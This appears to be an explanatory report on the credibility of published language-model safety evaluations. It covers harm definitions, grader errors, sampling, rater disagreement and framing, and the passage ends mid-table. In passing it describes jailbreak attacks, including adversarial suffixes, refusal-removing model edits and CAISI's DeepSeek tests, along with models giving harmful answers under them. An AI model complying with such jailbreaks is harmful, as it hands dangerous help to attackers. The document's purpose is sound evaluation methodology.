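# Can Published Safety Evaluations of Language Models Be Believed? Harm Definitions, Grading, Framing and Motives

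## What a published safety evaluation contains

A safety evaluation tests a language model on chosen prompts or tasks and reports how often its behaviour counts as harmful. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They produce text in response to text, and a user can ask one for help with a phishing email as easily as with a cover letter. Developers run safety evaluations before they release a model and publish the results in a system card. Universities, governments, security firms and campaign groups also run their own. The public usually sees the result as a percentage, which buyers, journalists and regulators cite as evidence that a model is safe or unsafe.

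Critics doubt many of these percentages. They argue that the definitions of harm are open to dispute, that graders make errors, that reports omit details readers need to check them, and that evaluators often have a stake in the result. Judging those complaints requires some knowledge of how evaluators produce the percentages.

### From a list of harms to a percentage

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, divides the design of an evaluation into deciding what to measure, deciding how to measure it and interpreting the results. For a figure on harmful answers, this involves six steps, any of which can change the final number: choosing harm categories, writing prompts, running the model in some configuration, grading the answers, combining the grades and writing the report.

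A harm category is a named class of output that the evaluation treats as harmful, such as weapons or misinformation, and the full list with its definitions is the taxonomy. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) documents its choice of categories unusually fully. A working group at MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, drew up 13 categories but wrote tests for only seven. It also limited the benchmark to one situation, an adult chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant. Very poor performance in the six untested categories, or in Hindi, would therefore not change a model's score. The group knew this, told readers not to use the preliminary version to judge any real system, and withheld the names of the models it had tried.

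A safety evaluation also contains a set of prompts. Vidgen and colleagues built 43,090 of them from templates, which gives wide coverage of fairly plain requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead uses conversations that OpenAI staff assembled to represent difficult cases from real use, concentrating on those where existing models were not yet responding well. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic, so a 10% failure rate on this set does not mean that the model fails 10% of its users.

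The configuration is everything that surrounds the model while it answers, and it can change the results considerably. For the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in seven languages across 16 policy areas and measured the share of answers that did not facilitate the harm. The share was 94.67% through the API, which software developers use, with no system prompt (a block of instructions placed ahead of the conversation). It was 99.53% on claude.ai, the consumer site, where Anthropic adds a system prompt to every conversation. The harmful-answer rates were therefore 5.33% and 0.47%, an elevenfold difference from the same underlying model. Neither figure includes the real-time probes and monitoring that Anthropic adds in production.

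In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a comparison of American models with those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. A jailbreak is a way of wording or altering a request to get past a model's training to refuse. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the models' weights locally instead of using the vendors' own services. The 94% figure therefore describes DeepSeek's bare model and doesn't show how the company's own app, with any filters the company adds, would have responded.

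A grader, which papers often call the "judge", then decides which answers are harmful. It may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a classifier (a program trained to sort text) or another language model. Evaluators also choose how strict to make it. Anthropic describes its own grading as "deliberately conservative". In its example, the model would decline to name a drug dose but go on to explain how to inject more safely. These answers failed because of the procedural detail, even though many of them discouraged drug use. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) found in *What Counts as Attack Success?* that graders also disagree on identical answers.

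Most evaluators combine the grades into an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the grader counts the model's answer as harmful. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming (attacking a model to find its faults), and 66 of them used this rate. For Anthropic's "harmless response rate" and OpenAI's "safe completion rate", by contrast, higher is better.

A language model can give a different answer each time someone asks the same question, so the evaluator has to decide how many tries to allow. If a request has a 1% chance of drawing a harmful answer on any one try, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. That calculation comes from Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, who took the number of tries from a published jailbreak study. They also took 160 requests from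 another team's study and, without using a jailbreak, sampled 50 answers to each from Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model, at a setting that makes its answers very varied. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 answers was harmful. The original team had reported 31% for single answers to the same requests. The graders and settings differed somewhat, so repetition cannot explain the whole gap, though it probably explains most of it.

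Both ways of counting are reasonable, but a reader needs to know which one produced the number. A patient attacker can try 50 times, and OpenAI uses a similar rule in some of its jailbreak tests, where the model passes only if it resists every one of a fixed number of attempts.

Readers have to learn from the report how harm was defined and graded. Wan and colleagues ask researchers to state their intended criterion of harm, the instructions they gave the grader, the version of the grading model and the score at which an answer counts as harmful. Developers' reports also need a record of corrections. OpenAI keeps a change log at the top of its card, and on September 22, 2026, nearly three weeks after publication, it announced there that it had misconfigured its health evaluations and was replacing the values.

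Full disclosure has drawbacks. Vidgen and colleagues released their prompts, taxonomy and annotation guidelines but held back the models' answers, because some might help a person do harm. They also expected to hide some of the prompts in later versions, because a developer can train a model on a public test, on purpose or by accident, and the model will then score well whatever its other weaknesses. They conceded that hiding prompts may reduce public trust in the benchmark.

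### Who publishes

Developers produce the longest reports, mostly about their own models. Anthropic states that it ran most of the evaluations in its card in-house. Academics publish papers, often on older or openly downloadable models. Security vendors sell testing or protection, and readers see some of their findings only in a customer's report. For example, Anthropic reports that the firm 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts against Fable 5.1 without obtaining output that an attacker could use as a weapon, and that another firm, Gray Swan, extracted useful information on two of 200 harmful or borderline queries. Campaign groups run tests to support the policies they argue for, such as stronger child protection.

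Governments sometimes state why they test models. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, explains that the DeepSeek evaluation responds to a presidential plan directing CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models. Some government percentages measure what a model can do when given a task, rather than its rate of harmful answers. In its 2026 evaluation of Kimi K3, an open-weight model, NIST reports a score of 32% on ExploitBench, which tracks how far a model gets in building a working attack on software. The score doesn't measure how often the model would refuse to build one.

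These labels are imprecise. Chouldechova and her co-authors wrote an academic paper, but they all work for Microsoft. The MLCommons group includes both university researchers and staff from companies whose products such a benchmark would grade.

### One hundred answers

A grader's mistakes can change a published figure. Suppose an evaluator sends a model 100 harmful requests, and 20 of the answers are truly harmful. The grader flags 18 of those 20 and wrongly flags eight of the other 80.

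| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

The evaluator counts 26 flags and reports an attack success rate of 26%. The true rate is 20%.

The grader's true positive rate, the share of truly harmful answers that it flags, is 18 out of 20, or 90%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless answers that it flags, is 8 out of 80, or 10%. Its precision, the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful, is 18 out of 26, or 69%. An evaluator could truthfully describe this grader as 90% accurate, since it grades 90 of the 100 answers correctly, even though nearly a third of the "successful attacks" in the report would be harmless answers.

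According to Chouldechova and colleagues, the reported rate of harm equals, on average, the true positive rate times the true rate of harm, plus the false positive rate times one minus the true rate of harm. Here that is 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.26.

Under this rule, the grader's errors make up more of the published figure as models become safer. If only two answers in 100 are truly harmful, the expected figure from the same grader is 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98, or 11.6%. That is nearly six times the true rate, and fewer than one flag in six is correct. A model that never gave a harmful answer would score 10%.

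A reader who knows both error rates can correct the reported figure. Subtracting the false positive rate from the reported figure, then dividing by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, gives (26 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 20%. But the evaluator can only learn the error rates by having people check a sample of the grades, and the reader can only make the correction if the evaluator publishes those rates.

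### The score as an estimate

The example assumed that 20 answers were truly harmful. In a real evaluation the true count is unknown, and the meaning of "truly harmful" isn't clear until someone defines it. Chouldechova and colleagues start from this problem and borrow a framework from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure things like democracy or intelligence indirectly.

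The framework starts from a broad idea such as "safety", which different people understand differently. The evaluator first defines it precisely. For an attack success rate, the definition must specify which answers count as harmful, which population of requests the claim covers, and what conditions the attacker works under, such as how many tries are allowed. These choices fix the probability that a request drawn from that population, under those conditions, produces a harmful answer. Statisticians call this quantity an estimand. The evaluator then builds the instrument, which consists of a list of prompts that stands in for the population and a grader that stands in for the definition of harm. Running it yields a score, which is an estimate of the estimand. In the invented example, the estimand is 20% and the estimate is 26%.

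Similarly, if 65% of the patients in a trial survive three years on a new drug, doctors care about the figure because it helps them estimate how long patients outside the trial will survive.

An evaluation can fail because its instrument is poor, as with the grader above, or because its definition is poor, even if the instrument works perfectly. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine an evaluator who defines undesirable behaviour as any answer containing the word "hibiscus". The definition is exact enough for a computer to apply without error, but the resulting percentage would have nothing to do with safety.

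More data fixes neither fault. Increasing the sample from 100 answers to 10,000 shrinks the margin for chance variation around the reported 26% from about nine points either way to about one. The evaluator can then report a rate between 25% and 27% with great confidence when the true rate is 20%. Anthropic prints a margin of ±0.73 points beside its 94.67%, but margins of that sort normally cover chance variation and leave out any consistent bias in the grader.

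The framework has limits, which its authors acknowledge. Much red teaming aims only to find out whether a model can be made to do something at all, and one clear example is enough for that. No framework removes disagreement about what is harmful, either. Two careful experts who disagree will write different definitions, and each definition will give a different correct count of harmful answers in the same set of 100.

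### What credibility means

A published evaluation is credible to the extent that the published material alone justifies a reader in believing its claim. Credibility therefore depends on the claim as much as on the test. The claim "Our grader flagged 26 of 100 answers" needs little support, while "This model gives harmful answers to a quarter of harmful requests" needs much more, so the same report may justify believing only the first.

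Four related ideas are easy to confuse with an evaluation's credibility. Validity is how well a test measures what it is meant to measure, and reliability is how consistently it gives the same result when repeated. Independence means the evaluator has no stake in the outcome. Honesty means the evaluator reports what it believes.

A university group with no commercial ties might grade a model's answers with a word list, counting an answer as harmful unless it contains a phrase such as "I can't help with that". If the model often handles dangerous requests by steering towards something safe without using a listed phrase, the group could report in good faith that 40% of its answers are harmful, and get the same result on a second run. The figure would be badly wrong even though the group is honest and independent and its measurement is reliable. If the group published a sample of answers with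 their grades, a reader could find the fault in ten minutes and would rightly reject the claim. A reader given only the percentage would have to rely on the group's reputation, which is some evidence of honesty but almost none that the word list grades accurately.

Suppose a company that sells safety filters reports that a popular chatbot, without a filter, gives harmful answers to 40% of harmful requests. The company profits if people believe this, but it also publishes every prompt and answer, the model's settings, the grader's instructions and all the grades. Wan and colleagues show that publishing nearly this much is practical, since they release model responses, evaluator judgments and human labels for research use, with a content warning. A sceptical reader can regrade a few hundred of the company's answers and rerun the prompts. If the results hold, the claim about those prompts deserves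 belief despite the company's motive. The reader still cannot tell from the files whether the company also ran other tests and left out those in which the chatbot did well.

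## How harmful output is defined

A company grading its model's answers and a sceptical reader regrading them both need a definition of harm. Besides listing categories, the definition must state what an answer in each category has to contain to count as harmful. For example, an explanation of how phishing emails work passes if the rule forbids only usable help with fraud, but fails if the rule forbids any discussion of fraud.

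Evaluators have many lists of risks to choose from. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) reports over 1,700 risks in its catalogue of published frameworks, about 200 of them added in that update.

### Borrowed definitions

Few research teams write their own definition of harm. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, which they chose from 433 found in six academic archives in June 2025. Five of the 76 developed a definition of harmfulness, 23 adopted one from earlier work, 23 gave none, and 18 left the definition to the model that did the grading. These counts overlap because some papers did more than one of these. For taxonomies of harm, 53 papers reused an existing list, 19 used none and four proposed one.

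Readers can compare figures more easily when teams borrow the same definition of harm, but borrowing causes problems when the definition was written for a different purpose. Wan and colleagues found that teams' sources include a 2017 dataset of toxic Wikipedia comments, the acceptable use policies of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A company writes a usage policy to tell customers what it will tolerate. It may ban some things because they are dangerous and others because they would embarrass the company or get it sued, and it can rewrite the policy at any time. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that OpenAI has changed its policy several times since one team built test prompts from it. When researchers cite "OpenAI's policy" without a date, readers can't be sure what the researchers counted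 as harmful.

Leaving the definition to the grading model is harder to defend. Wan and colleagues reproduce a grading prompt that has a model rate a text from 1 to 5 for its "destructiveness or degree of harm" without defining either term. The working definition is then whatever the grading model learned in training. Readers can't look it up, and it may change when the developer updates the model.

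The review covers only papers at academic venues that describe their work as red teaming, so it may miss preprints and industry reports. One author coded each paper, and then both authors checked the codes together. The counts describe those 76 papers and can't be applied to system cards.

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a broader review, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) found something similar. They coded 210 safety benchmarks by hand and warn that their counts only indicate trends. The makers of 79 benchmarks (38%) explicitly based their definitions or measures on an established framework, an outside regulation or a societal standard. Only 72 benchmarks specified which risks they did not cover. Thirty-six distinguished between degrees of harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for where they drew the lines. In the other 22, the severity scale came from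 the makers' own judgement, a language model's labels or no stated source.

### Four contested categories

The choice of list matters because the lists differ on political content, adult content, misinformation and copyright, though they largely agree on weapons and hacking.

AILuminate, the successor to the preliminary MLCommons benchmark, has 12 categories and 24,000 English prompts (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025). Of the 76 papers in Wan and colleagues' review, 10 used Llama Guard, a Meta classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe, which is more than used any other classifier. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists Llama Guard's 14 categories. NVIDIA hosts another safety classifier, with 23 categories. HarmBench is a public set of harmful requests with its own grader (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024).

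| | AILuminate | Llama Guard | HarmBench | NVIDIA-hosted classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political content | Voting advice without a disclaimer | Elections | No separate category | One category for political content, misinformation and conspiracy |
| Adult content | Pornography and erotic chat (optional) | Sexual content | No separate category | Sexual content |
| Misinformation | No separate category | No separate category | Misinformation and disinformation | Shares a category with political content |
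| Copyright | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Copyright violations | Copyright, trademark and plagiarism |

The AILuminate rule on elections is based only on whether an answer gives advice and whether it includes a disclaimer. Ghosh and colleagues tell raters to ignore whether the advice appears to be true. A chatbot that gives the correct closing time for polling stations and adds nothing else therefore breaks the rule, while one that gives the wrong time but tells the user to check with an official source passes. Llama Guard's elections category covers factually incorrect information about voting, so a grader that followed its wording would reverse both verdicts.

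AILuminate's rules don't forbid political campaigning, but the version of OpenAI's policy that Chouldechova and colleagues examined barred customers from political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at particular demographic groups. An accurate, persuasive campaign leaflet for pensioners would break that policy without breaking any AILuminate rule. AILuminate also permits answers that demean people for their political affiliation, because its hate category protects only "sensitive personal characteristics", and Ghosh and colleagues don't count political affiliation among them.

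Ghosh and colleagues call sexual content a contextual hazard. It is unacceptable in an app for children, but another company may sell it as a feature, so anyone applying the standard may leave the category out. The category of sex-related crimes is required, but definitions differ on which crimes it includes. QCRI's *LLaMA Guard 4*, a copy of that classifier's definitions on a Qatar Computing Research Institute site, lists prostitution, which some countries allow. The AILuminate definition doesn't mention it.

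AILuminate has no misinformation category. Its defamation rule is a partial substitute, covering verifiably false statements that are likely to damage a living person's reputation. A fabricated news story that names nobody but claims a vaccine kills thousands would probably pass. HarmBench has a category for such requests. Leaving out this category affects results. When Wan and colleagues compared graders, OpenAI's moderation classifier, which also lacks the category, missed 35 harmful answers, and 23 of them were replies to misinformation requests.

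All the sources in the table list copyright, but they define it differently. For Ghosh and colleagues, an answer is unacceptable if it "may violate" intellectual property rights. The shorter definition that MLCommons prints beside its results omits "may". A long quotation from a novel may violate the author's rights in almost any setting, but whether it does depends on the country, the licence and the use. Mazeika and colleagues avoided the legal question by testing whether a model reproduces the protected text, which a computer can check by comparing the output with the original. Their test is easier to apply consistently, but it also flags some lawful quotation.

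These differences can change a published figure more than a careless grader does. In the invented evaluation described earlier, 20 of 100 answers were truly harmful. If ten of those were fake news stories, six were pornographic and four explained how to make a weapon, a flawless grader would report 10% under AILuminate, or 4% if the evaluator had left out sexual content. The same grader would report 14% under HarmBench's categories.

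Category lists based on the same taxonomy can still define harm differently. NVIDIA, which also hosts Llama Guard 4, describes the model's categories as the MLCommons taxonomy plus one for abuse of tools that run computer code. Yet QCRI's copy counts any specialised financial, medical or legal advice as a violation, while Ghosh and colleagues count such advice only if it lacks a disclaimer. A chatbot that suggests a treatment and tells the user to see a doctor would therefore fail only under QCRI's wording. Meta also lets users rewrite the category descriptions, so readers can't tell what counted as harmful in a study graded with Llama Guard unless the researchers print the descriptions they used.

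Some subjects are missing because of how the tests work. MLCommons left bias out of AILuminate's first version because the benchmark grades single answers, and bias may show only over a longer conversation or across many conversations. Yu and colleagues found that 143 of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed rely on single-turn exchanges, and that 170 evaluate only risks that their makers had defined in advance. Benchmarks limited to predefined risks will rarely reveal a problem that nobody thought to list.

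### Chinese narratives and core socialist values

Governments disagree about political content even more sharply than companies do. When CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with American ones in 2025, it measured how often they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives as well as how well they resisted jailbreaks. It reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading narratives as the American reference models, and presented this as a shortcoming alongside the security weaknesses.

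TC260-003 (2024), a document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, sets basic security requirements for generative AI services and lists 31 risks. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", which includes inciting people to subvert state power and harming the national image. Providers have to show that their model refuses at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The second sample includes questions about China's political system and history, so a model that avoids those subjects entirely also fails.

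Evaluators can reach opposite results on the same answers if they use different definitions of harm. When a user asks about the status of Taiwan, an evaluator in Washington could mark a model down for repeating Beijing's position, while one in Beijing could mark it down for rejecting that position. This could happen even if both evaluators were competent and graded with perfect consistency.

CAISI's stated complaint, however, is that the narratives are inaccurate or misleading, while TC260-003 doesn't make falsehood a condition. A true report of official wrongdoing can also harm a country's image. Readers can therefore check part of CAISI's finding by comparing a date or death toll that a model gives with the historical record, which the Chinese rule doesn't call for. Whether a narrative is misleading is harder to test, since it depends on what a fair account would have included.

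CAISI also chose which country's narratives to look for. Its result supports the claim that DeepSeek's models repeat Chinese state narratives more often than the American models it tested. Showing that DeepSeek's models are more prone to state propaganda in general would require running the same test with American or Russian narratives. That gap would remain even if CAISI had no national interest in the result.

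### Raters who disagree

People from the same country can also disagree about the same answers. Evaluators often collect a few ratings for each answer and keep the majority view, which hides this disagreement. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) built the *DICES Dataset* to preserve it. In one part, 123 American raters each judged the safety of the same 350 conversations between people and a chatbot. In another, 173 raters in the United States and India judged 990 conversations, and each conversation received dozens of ratings.

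With so many ratings for each conversation, the researchers could compare groups of raters as well as individuals. Judgements of safety varied with raters' demographic background, including race, gender and age. Disagreement caused by carelessness tends to cancel out across a large group of raters, but differences between demographic groups don't, so the result depends on whom the evaluator hires.

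Suppose, for example, that raters from group A flag 20% of a model's answers as unsafe and raters from group B flag 40%. A panel of 80 As and 20 Bs will flag 24% on average, and an evenly split panel will flag 30%. Majority voting can make the imbalance worse. If every B and no A objects to an answer, the panel of 80 and 20 records it as harmless, and anyone who sees only the final labels won't know that a fifth of the raters objected.

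Ghosh and colleagues try to prevent this by instructing raters to judge each answer strictly by the written policy, whatever their own beliefs. Raters should treat a truly ambiguous answer as benign and send a borderline one for further review. A character in a story may encourage a bank robbery, but the chatbot itself may not. The chatbot may repeat common knowledge, as a search engine would, unless the user shows malicious intent. It may not combine scattered facts into a plan for a crime.

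Rules this detailed probably make raters agree more, but they also move the value judgement from the raters to the people who wrote the policy. At MLCommons, those people were a working group that chose the hazards by consensus. Anyone could join, but most members were researchers and engineers. The group applies the same rules in every country, so an Indian rater and an American rater who follow the policy may give identical grades that neither would have given without it. Their agreement makes the measurement more reliable, but it doesn't show that the policy matches what people in either country regard as harmful.

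Yu and colleagues argue that evaluators should treat disagreement between groups as information, and should state whether a definition of harm reflects experts, a policy document or the people affected. That seems right when the groups differ over values, but if they differ over a fact, such as whether a medicine is dangerous, the evaluator should look it up.

### Prompts in the wrong category

An evaluator can define a category carefully and then fill it with requests that barely belong there. Chu and colleagues wrote ten requests for each of 16 categories, which they took from the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. When sent once with no jailbreak, between 31% and 52% of the requests succeeded, depending on the model. In some categories, including adult content, the rate was as high as 80% to 94%. Chouldechova and colleagues later put the same 160 requests to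 Llama 2 fifty times each.

Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and concluded that many were harmless, rather than that the models were remarkably unsafe. In the adult category, one request was for tips on using adult dating apps, and another was for an explanation of how subscriptions to adult websites work. No reasonable reading of the companies' policies would forbid answering either.

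They then compared all ten requests in the "political activities" category with the policy OpenAI probably had in force at the time. Answering one would clearly have violated the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly not violations.

Many of the problems came from the words "can you". A request such as "Can you generate campaign materials...?" may be an order or a question about the model's abilities. Most of the requests also named no candidate, party or issue. Sample answers from Llama 3, a Meta model, show how little could count as a "successful attack". When asked for persuasive scripts for calling constituents, the model wrote a greeting with blanks for the candidate's name and office. When asked for campaign emails aimed at different demographic groups, it offered three short outlines, two of which read like a company's marketing. It refused the one request that clearly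 broke the policy, which asked how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages.

Llama 3 replied in some form to nine requests and refused one. A grader that looks only for refusals would report an attack success rate of 90%. Counting only the seven borderline answers as harmful gives 70%, and counting only clear violations gives 0%. Chu and colleagues had highlighted political activities as the category with the highest success rate on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at over 80%, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading, and the requests support their view.

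Their audit is small and relies on judgement. It covers only one category in full, and the auditors are also the study's critics. They draw the line between clear and borderline violations inconsistently. They class advice on targeting undecided voters as a clear violation but advice on personalising outreach to individual voters as borderline, although both are how-to advice and both classifications depend on whether advice counts as "facilitating" a campaign. Another auditor might find two clear violations or none, but is very unlikely to find ten.

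Harmless prompts can push a score up or down. Suppose 30 of an evaluator's 100 prompts are harmless, and the model answers all 30, refuses 56 of the harmful ones and gives harmful help with the other 14. The true rate on harmful requests is 14 out of 70, or 20%. Counting every answer other than a refusal as harmful gives 44%. Correctly judging the content of each answer gives 14%, because the total still includes the harmless prompts. A reader who suspects that a test contains weak prompts therefore needs to know how the answers were graded to tell whether the figure is too high or too low.

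Poorly matched prompts also make comparisons between categories unreliable. If a model fails 60% of the adult prompts and 20% of the hate prompts, it may be worse at handling adult content, or the adult prompts may have been harder to handle safely. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a novice's test in one subject and a graduate's test in another. The comparison would be meaningful if each set of prompts reflected what people really ask in that area, but few evaluators attempt this.

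Even prompts that belong under one label can differ in kind. Yu and colleagues cite an analysis that found distinct groups among requests labelled "violent wrongdoing", such as planning an operation and acting out a story. A single percentage for the category averages over these groups. Yu and colleagues make the same complaint about HarmBench's overall attack success rate, which combines categories as different as copyright and weapons.

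Outsiders can do an audit like this one only if the evaluator publishes the prompts. Ghosh and colleagues released a tenth of their practice set, about 1,200 prompts, and keep the official test confidential. They bought the prompts from three suppliers and checked the quality themselves, partly by having 15 volunteers each review 30 to 50 prompts for realism. That is at most 750 readings across four languages, while the benchmark has 24,000 prompts in English alone. Checking for realism also doesn't establish whether a harmful answer to a prompt would fall under that prompt's category.

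### If harm is a value judgement

This disagreement suggests a broader argument that no harm score is credible because harm is a value judgement. The argument has three premises, and some could be true even if others are false.

The argument begins with the claim, which is largely true, that calling an output harmful means judging it by some value. A chemist can determine whether a recipe for a poison would work, but deciding whether a chatbot should be allowed to print it requires a value judgment. Yu and colleagues make the same distinction when they contrast safety benchmarks with tests of ability. GPT-5 writes more coherently and knows more than GPT-2, so it could help someone design a weapon when GPT-2 could not, and an evaluator might judge it worse for that reason.

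The next premise, that evidence can't settle a disagreement about values, is partly right, but it applies to fewer of the disputes above than it seems to. Some of them are partly about facts. Researchers could find out whether a disclaimer on medical advice protects anyone, and the answer might reconcile the two rules on specialised advice. Other disputes are narrow. AILuminate and Llama Guard differ over disclaimers and prostitution, but both classify the sexual exploitation of children as harmful. No experiment will settle the remaining disagreements about values, such as whether pornography for adults is harmful at all.

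The argument fails because it assumes that nobody has good reason to believe a number that depends on something evidence can't settle. A poverty rate depends on where a government draws the poverty line, and people disagree about the line for moral and political reasons. Once the government has drawn it, anyone with the data can check whether a claim like "12% of households are poor by this definition" is true, even if they disagree with the definition.

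A harm score can work the same way. "Under the AILuminate rules, 10% of these answers are violations" is a conditional claim. Someone who finds the rule on voting advice absurd can still apply it to the answers and check the figure. The evaluator only has to state the rule and apply it accurately, not prove that it is correct.

The conditional claim may be checkable and still worthless, like a perfect count of the answers that contain "hibiscus". That is an objection to the definition, and people can argue with reasons about which definitions are worth using. A definition of harm that leaves out weapons and counts the name of a flower is bad by almost anybody's values. The rule that fails a correct polling time is a milder case, because it also guards against chatbots that confidently give wrong answers.

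A better objection is that people's values still influence how they apply the definition. Ghosh and colleagues ask raters whether an answer would "demean" someone, and two raters may read that word differently for the same reasons that they disagree about harm. This makes the conditional claim less precise. Evaluators can measure the effect by having several raters from different backgrounds apply the same rule to the same answers, and can publish how often they agree. If the raters agree on 97 answers in 100, the vagueness of the rule accounts for little of the score. If they agree on 60, the rule is too vague, and the evaluator should rewrite it or report a range of scores.

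People who report a safety evaluation also tend to leave out its conditions. An evaluator finds a chatbot unsafe "under these rules", and the headline leaves out the rules. Readers can recover them only if the evaluator stated them, which the 23 red-teaming papers without a definition never did. The sceptic is right about those papers, though for a narrower reason than the general argument that harm involves values. Their scores are hard to believe because nobody outside the team can tell which values went into them.

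Stating a value judgement also lets readers disagree with it precisely. Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark on how chatbots respond to American teenagers in distress, and took its severity levels, which run from 0 to 3, from a clinical instrument. With experts' help they assigned the levels weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, so a level 3 case counts ten times as much as a level 1 case. These weights are value judgements, but they are in print and the other inputs are in a public repository, so a reader who thinks a level 2 case deserves 0.7 can change the weight and recalculate the result.

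## How answers are graded

A written definition of harm affects a score only through the grader that applies it to the answers. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 39 used a trained classifier, 35 used a language model with written instructions, 14 used a list of refusal phrases and 13 used human graders. Some papers used more than one of these.

Wan and colleagues give an example for which the grading methods give different results. A user asks a model to write fake news, and the model writes an obviously joking headline about a Tesla that runs on pizza, then adds that the story is false. In a sense the model has done what the user asked, but it is hard to see how the headline could hurt anyone.

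### What each grader looks at

The simplest grader is the kind of word list described in the first section, which counts any answer without a refusal phrase as harmful. The pizza story contains no such phrase, so the joke counts as a successful attack. A word list can also misclassify a harmful answer as a refusal. Wan and colleagues used a standard list of 37 phrases that includes "never", "is not" and "Hello!", so a phishing guide that tells the reader never to send two emails from the same address would count as a refusal.

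*HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 20 graders of different kinds. For each harmful request, it used four harmful answers, three safe ones and five that were off-topic or useless. A grader earned half a mark for a request if it scored every harmful answer above every safe one, and up to another half for how it ranked the off-topic and useless answers. Phrase-matching methods averaged 0.005 or less out of 1, the best classifier 0.613 and the best language-model grader 0.750. These averages are much lower than ordinary accuracy would be, because one slip among the seven harmful and safe answers loses the whole mark. An older technique that counts the words an answer shares with a known harmful answer did best, at 0.823, but it only works if the evaluator already has such an answer for every request.

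A classifier learns from examples labelled harmful or harmless, and its results depend on those examples and on how much of the exchange it receives. OpenAI's moderation classifier, as Wan and colleagues used it, receives only the answer, and it sometimes flags a refusal for mentioning bombs. Llama Guard 3 receives both the request and the answer, and classifies the text as safe or unsafe. The HarmBench classifier receives the request and the first 1,500 characters of the answer, and checks whether the answer is an unambiguous example of what was requested.

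Classifiers may grade the pizza story differently because some have a misinformation category and others don't. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, classifiers disagreed about a similar answer, an absurd fake news story in which pirates demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's classifier flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier treated it as parody. The researchers also tried a classifier trained to detect toxic language, but left it out of their comparison. It flagged three of 1,040 answers and missed all 48 harmful ones, because instructions for a crime can be politely worded.

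An evaluator can instead send the answer to a language model with a rubric, a set of written instructions on what to count as harmful. A rubric could exclude parody or include any completed fake headline. This flexibility is only useful if the model follows the rubric, and the evidence that models do so is mixed.

Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, grade answers using several published rubrics. Under a rubric that was vague about whether an answer had to be useful, answers that merely repeated the harmful request averaged 4.66 out of 5 for harmfulness. Under another, which counted non-specific answers as refusals, the same answers averaged 0.015 out of 1. The wording of a rubric can therefore change scores a great deal. But GPT-4o didn't always follow the wording. A different rubric explicitly classed agreeing to help without giving any harmful content as safe, yet GPT-4o gave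 such answers an average of 0.96 out of 1, including one that promised a step-by-step guide to stealing a neighbour's puppy and then stopped.

*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 grading models, including three built specifically for safety, would follow rubrics that departed from common ideas of harm, for instance by declaring sexual content acceptable. The models mostly kept to the idea of safety they had learned in training. Giving them facts apparently worked better than redefining harm. They graded more accurately when the researchers explained recent slang that made a request hard to interpret. Most of these tests asked the models to judge users' requests rather than answers, though Alloula and colleagues report a consistent pattern for both.

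That finding limits what a reader can conclude from a published rubric. The claim "Under these rules, 10% of the answers are violations" is true only if the grader applied these rules. The rubric contains the evaluator's instructions, but someone has to check a sample of the grades to find out whether the grader followed them.

Human raters can recognise a joke, but they also need a rule for grading it. In Wan and colleagues' study, the first author used a rule that varied with the severity of the request. For weapons or hacking, an answer counted as harmful if it agreed to help and gave steps, even if the steps wouldn't fully work. For fake news or insults, the content had to be able to cause harm, so obvious jokes like the pizza story wouldn't count as harmful. Raters also need to know the subject. A programmer can tell whether a piece of code would run, but may believe an invented event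 in a country they know little about.

### Eight graders, one set of answers

Wan and colleagues had each of eight graders judge the same 2,080 answers. They produced the answers by using two attacks on each of two Meta models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, with 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection. One attack adds a machine-generated string of characters to the request. The other alters the model so that it rarely refuses.

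The first author also labelled the 1,040 answers from the added-string attack without seeing the graders' verdicts, and found 48 harmful, 22 from Llama 2 (4.2%) and 26 from Llama 3 (5.0%). The eight graders' harm rates for the same answers ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

| Grader | Llama 2 rate | Llama 3 rate | Harmful answers caught (of 48) | False alarms (of 992) | Kappa |
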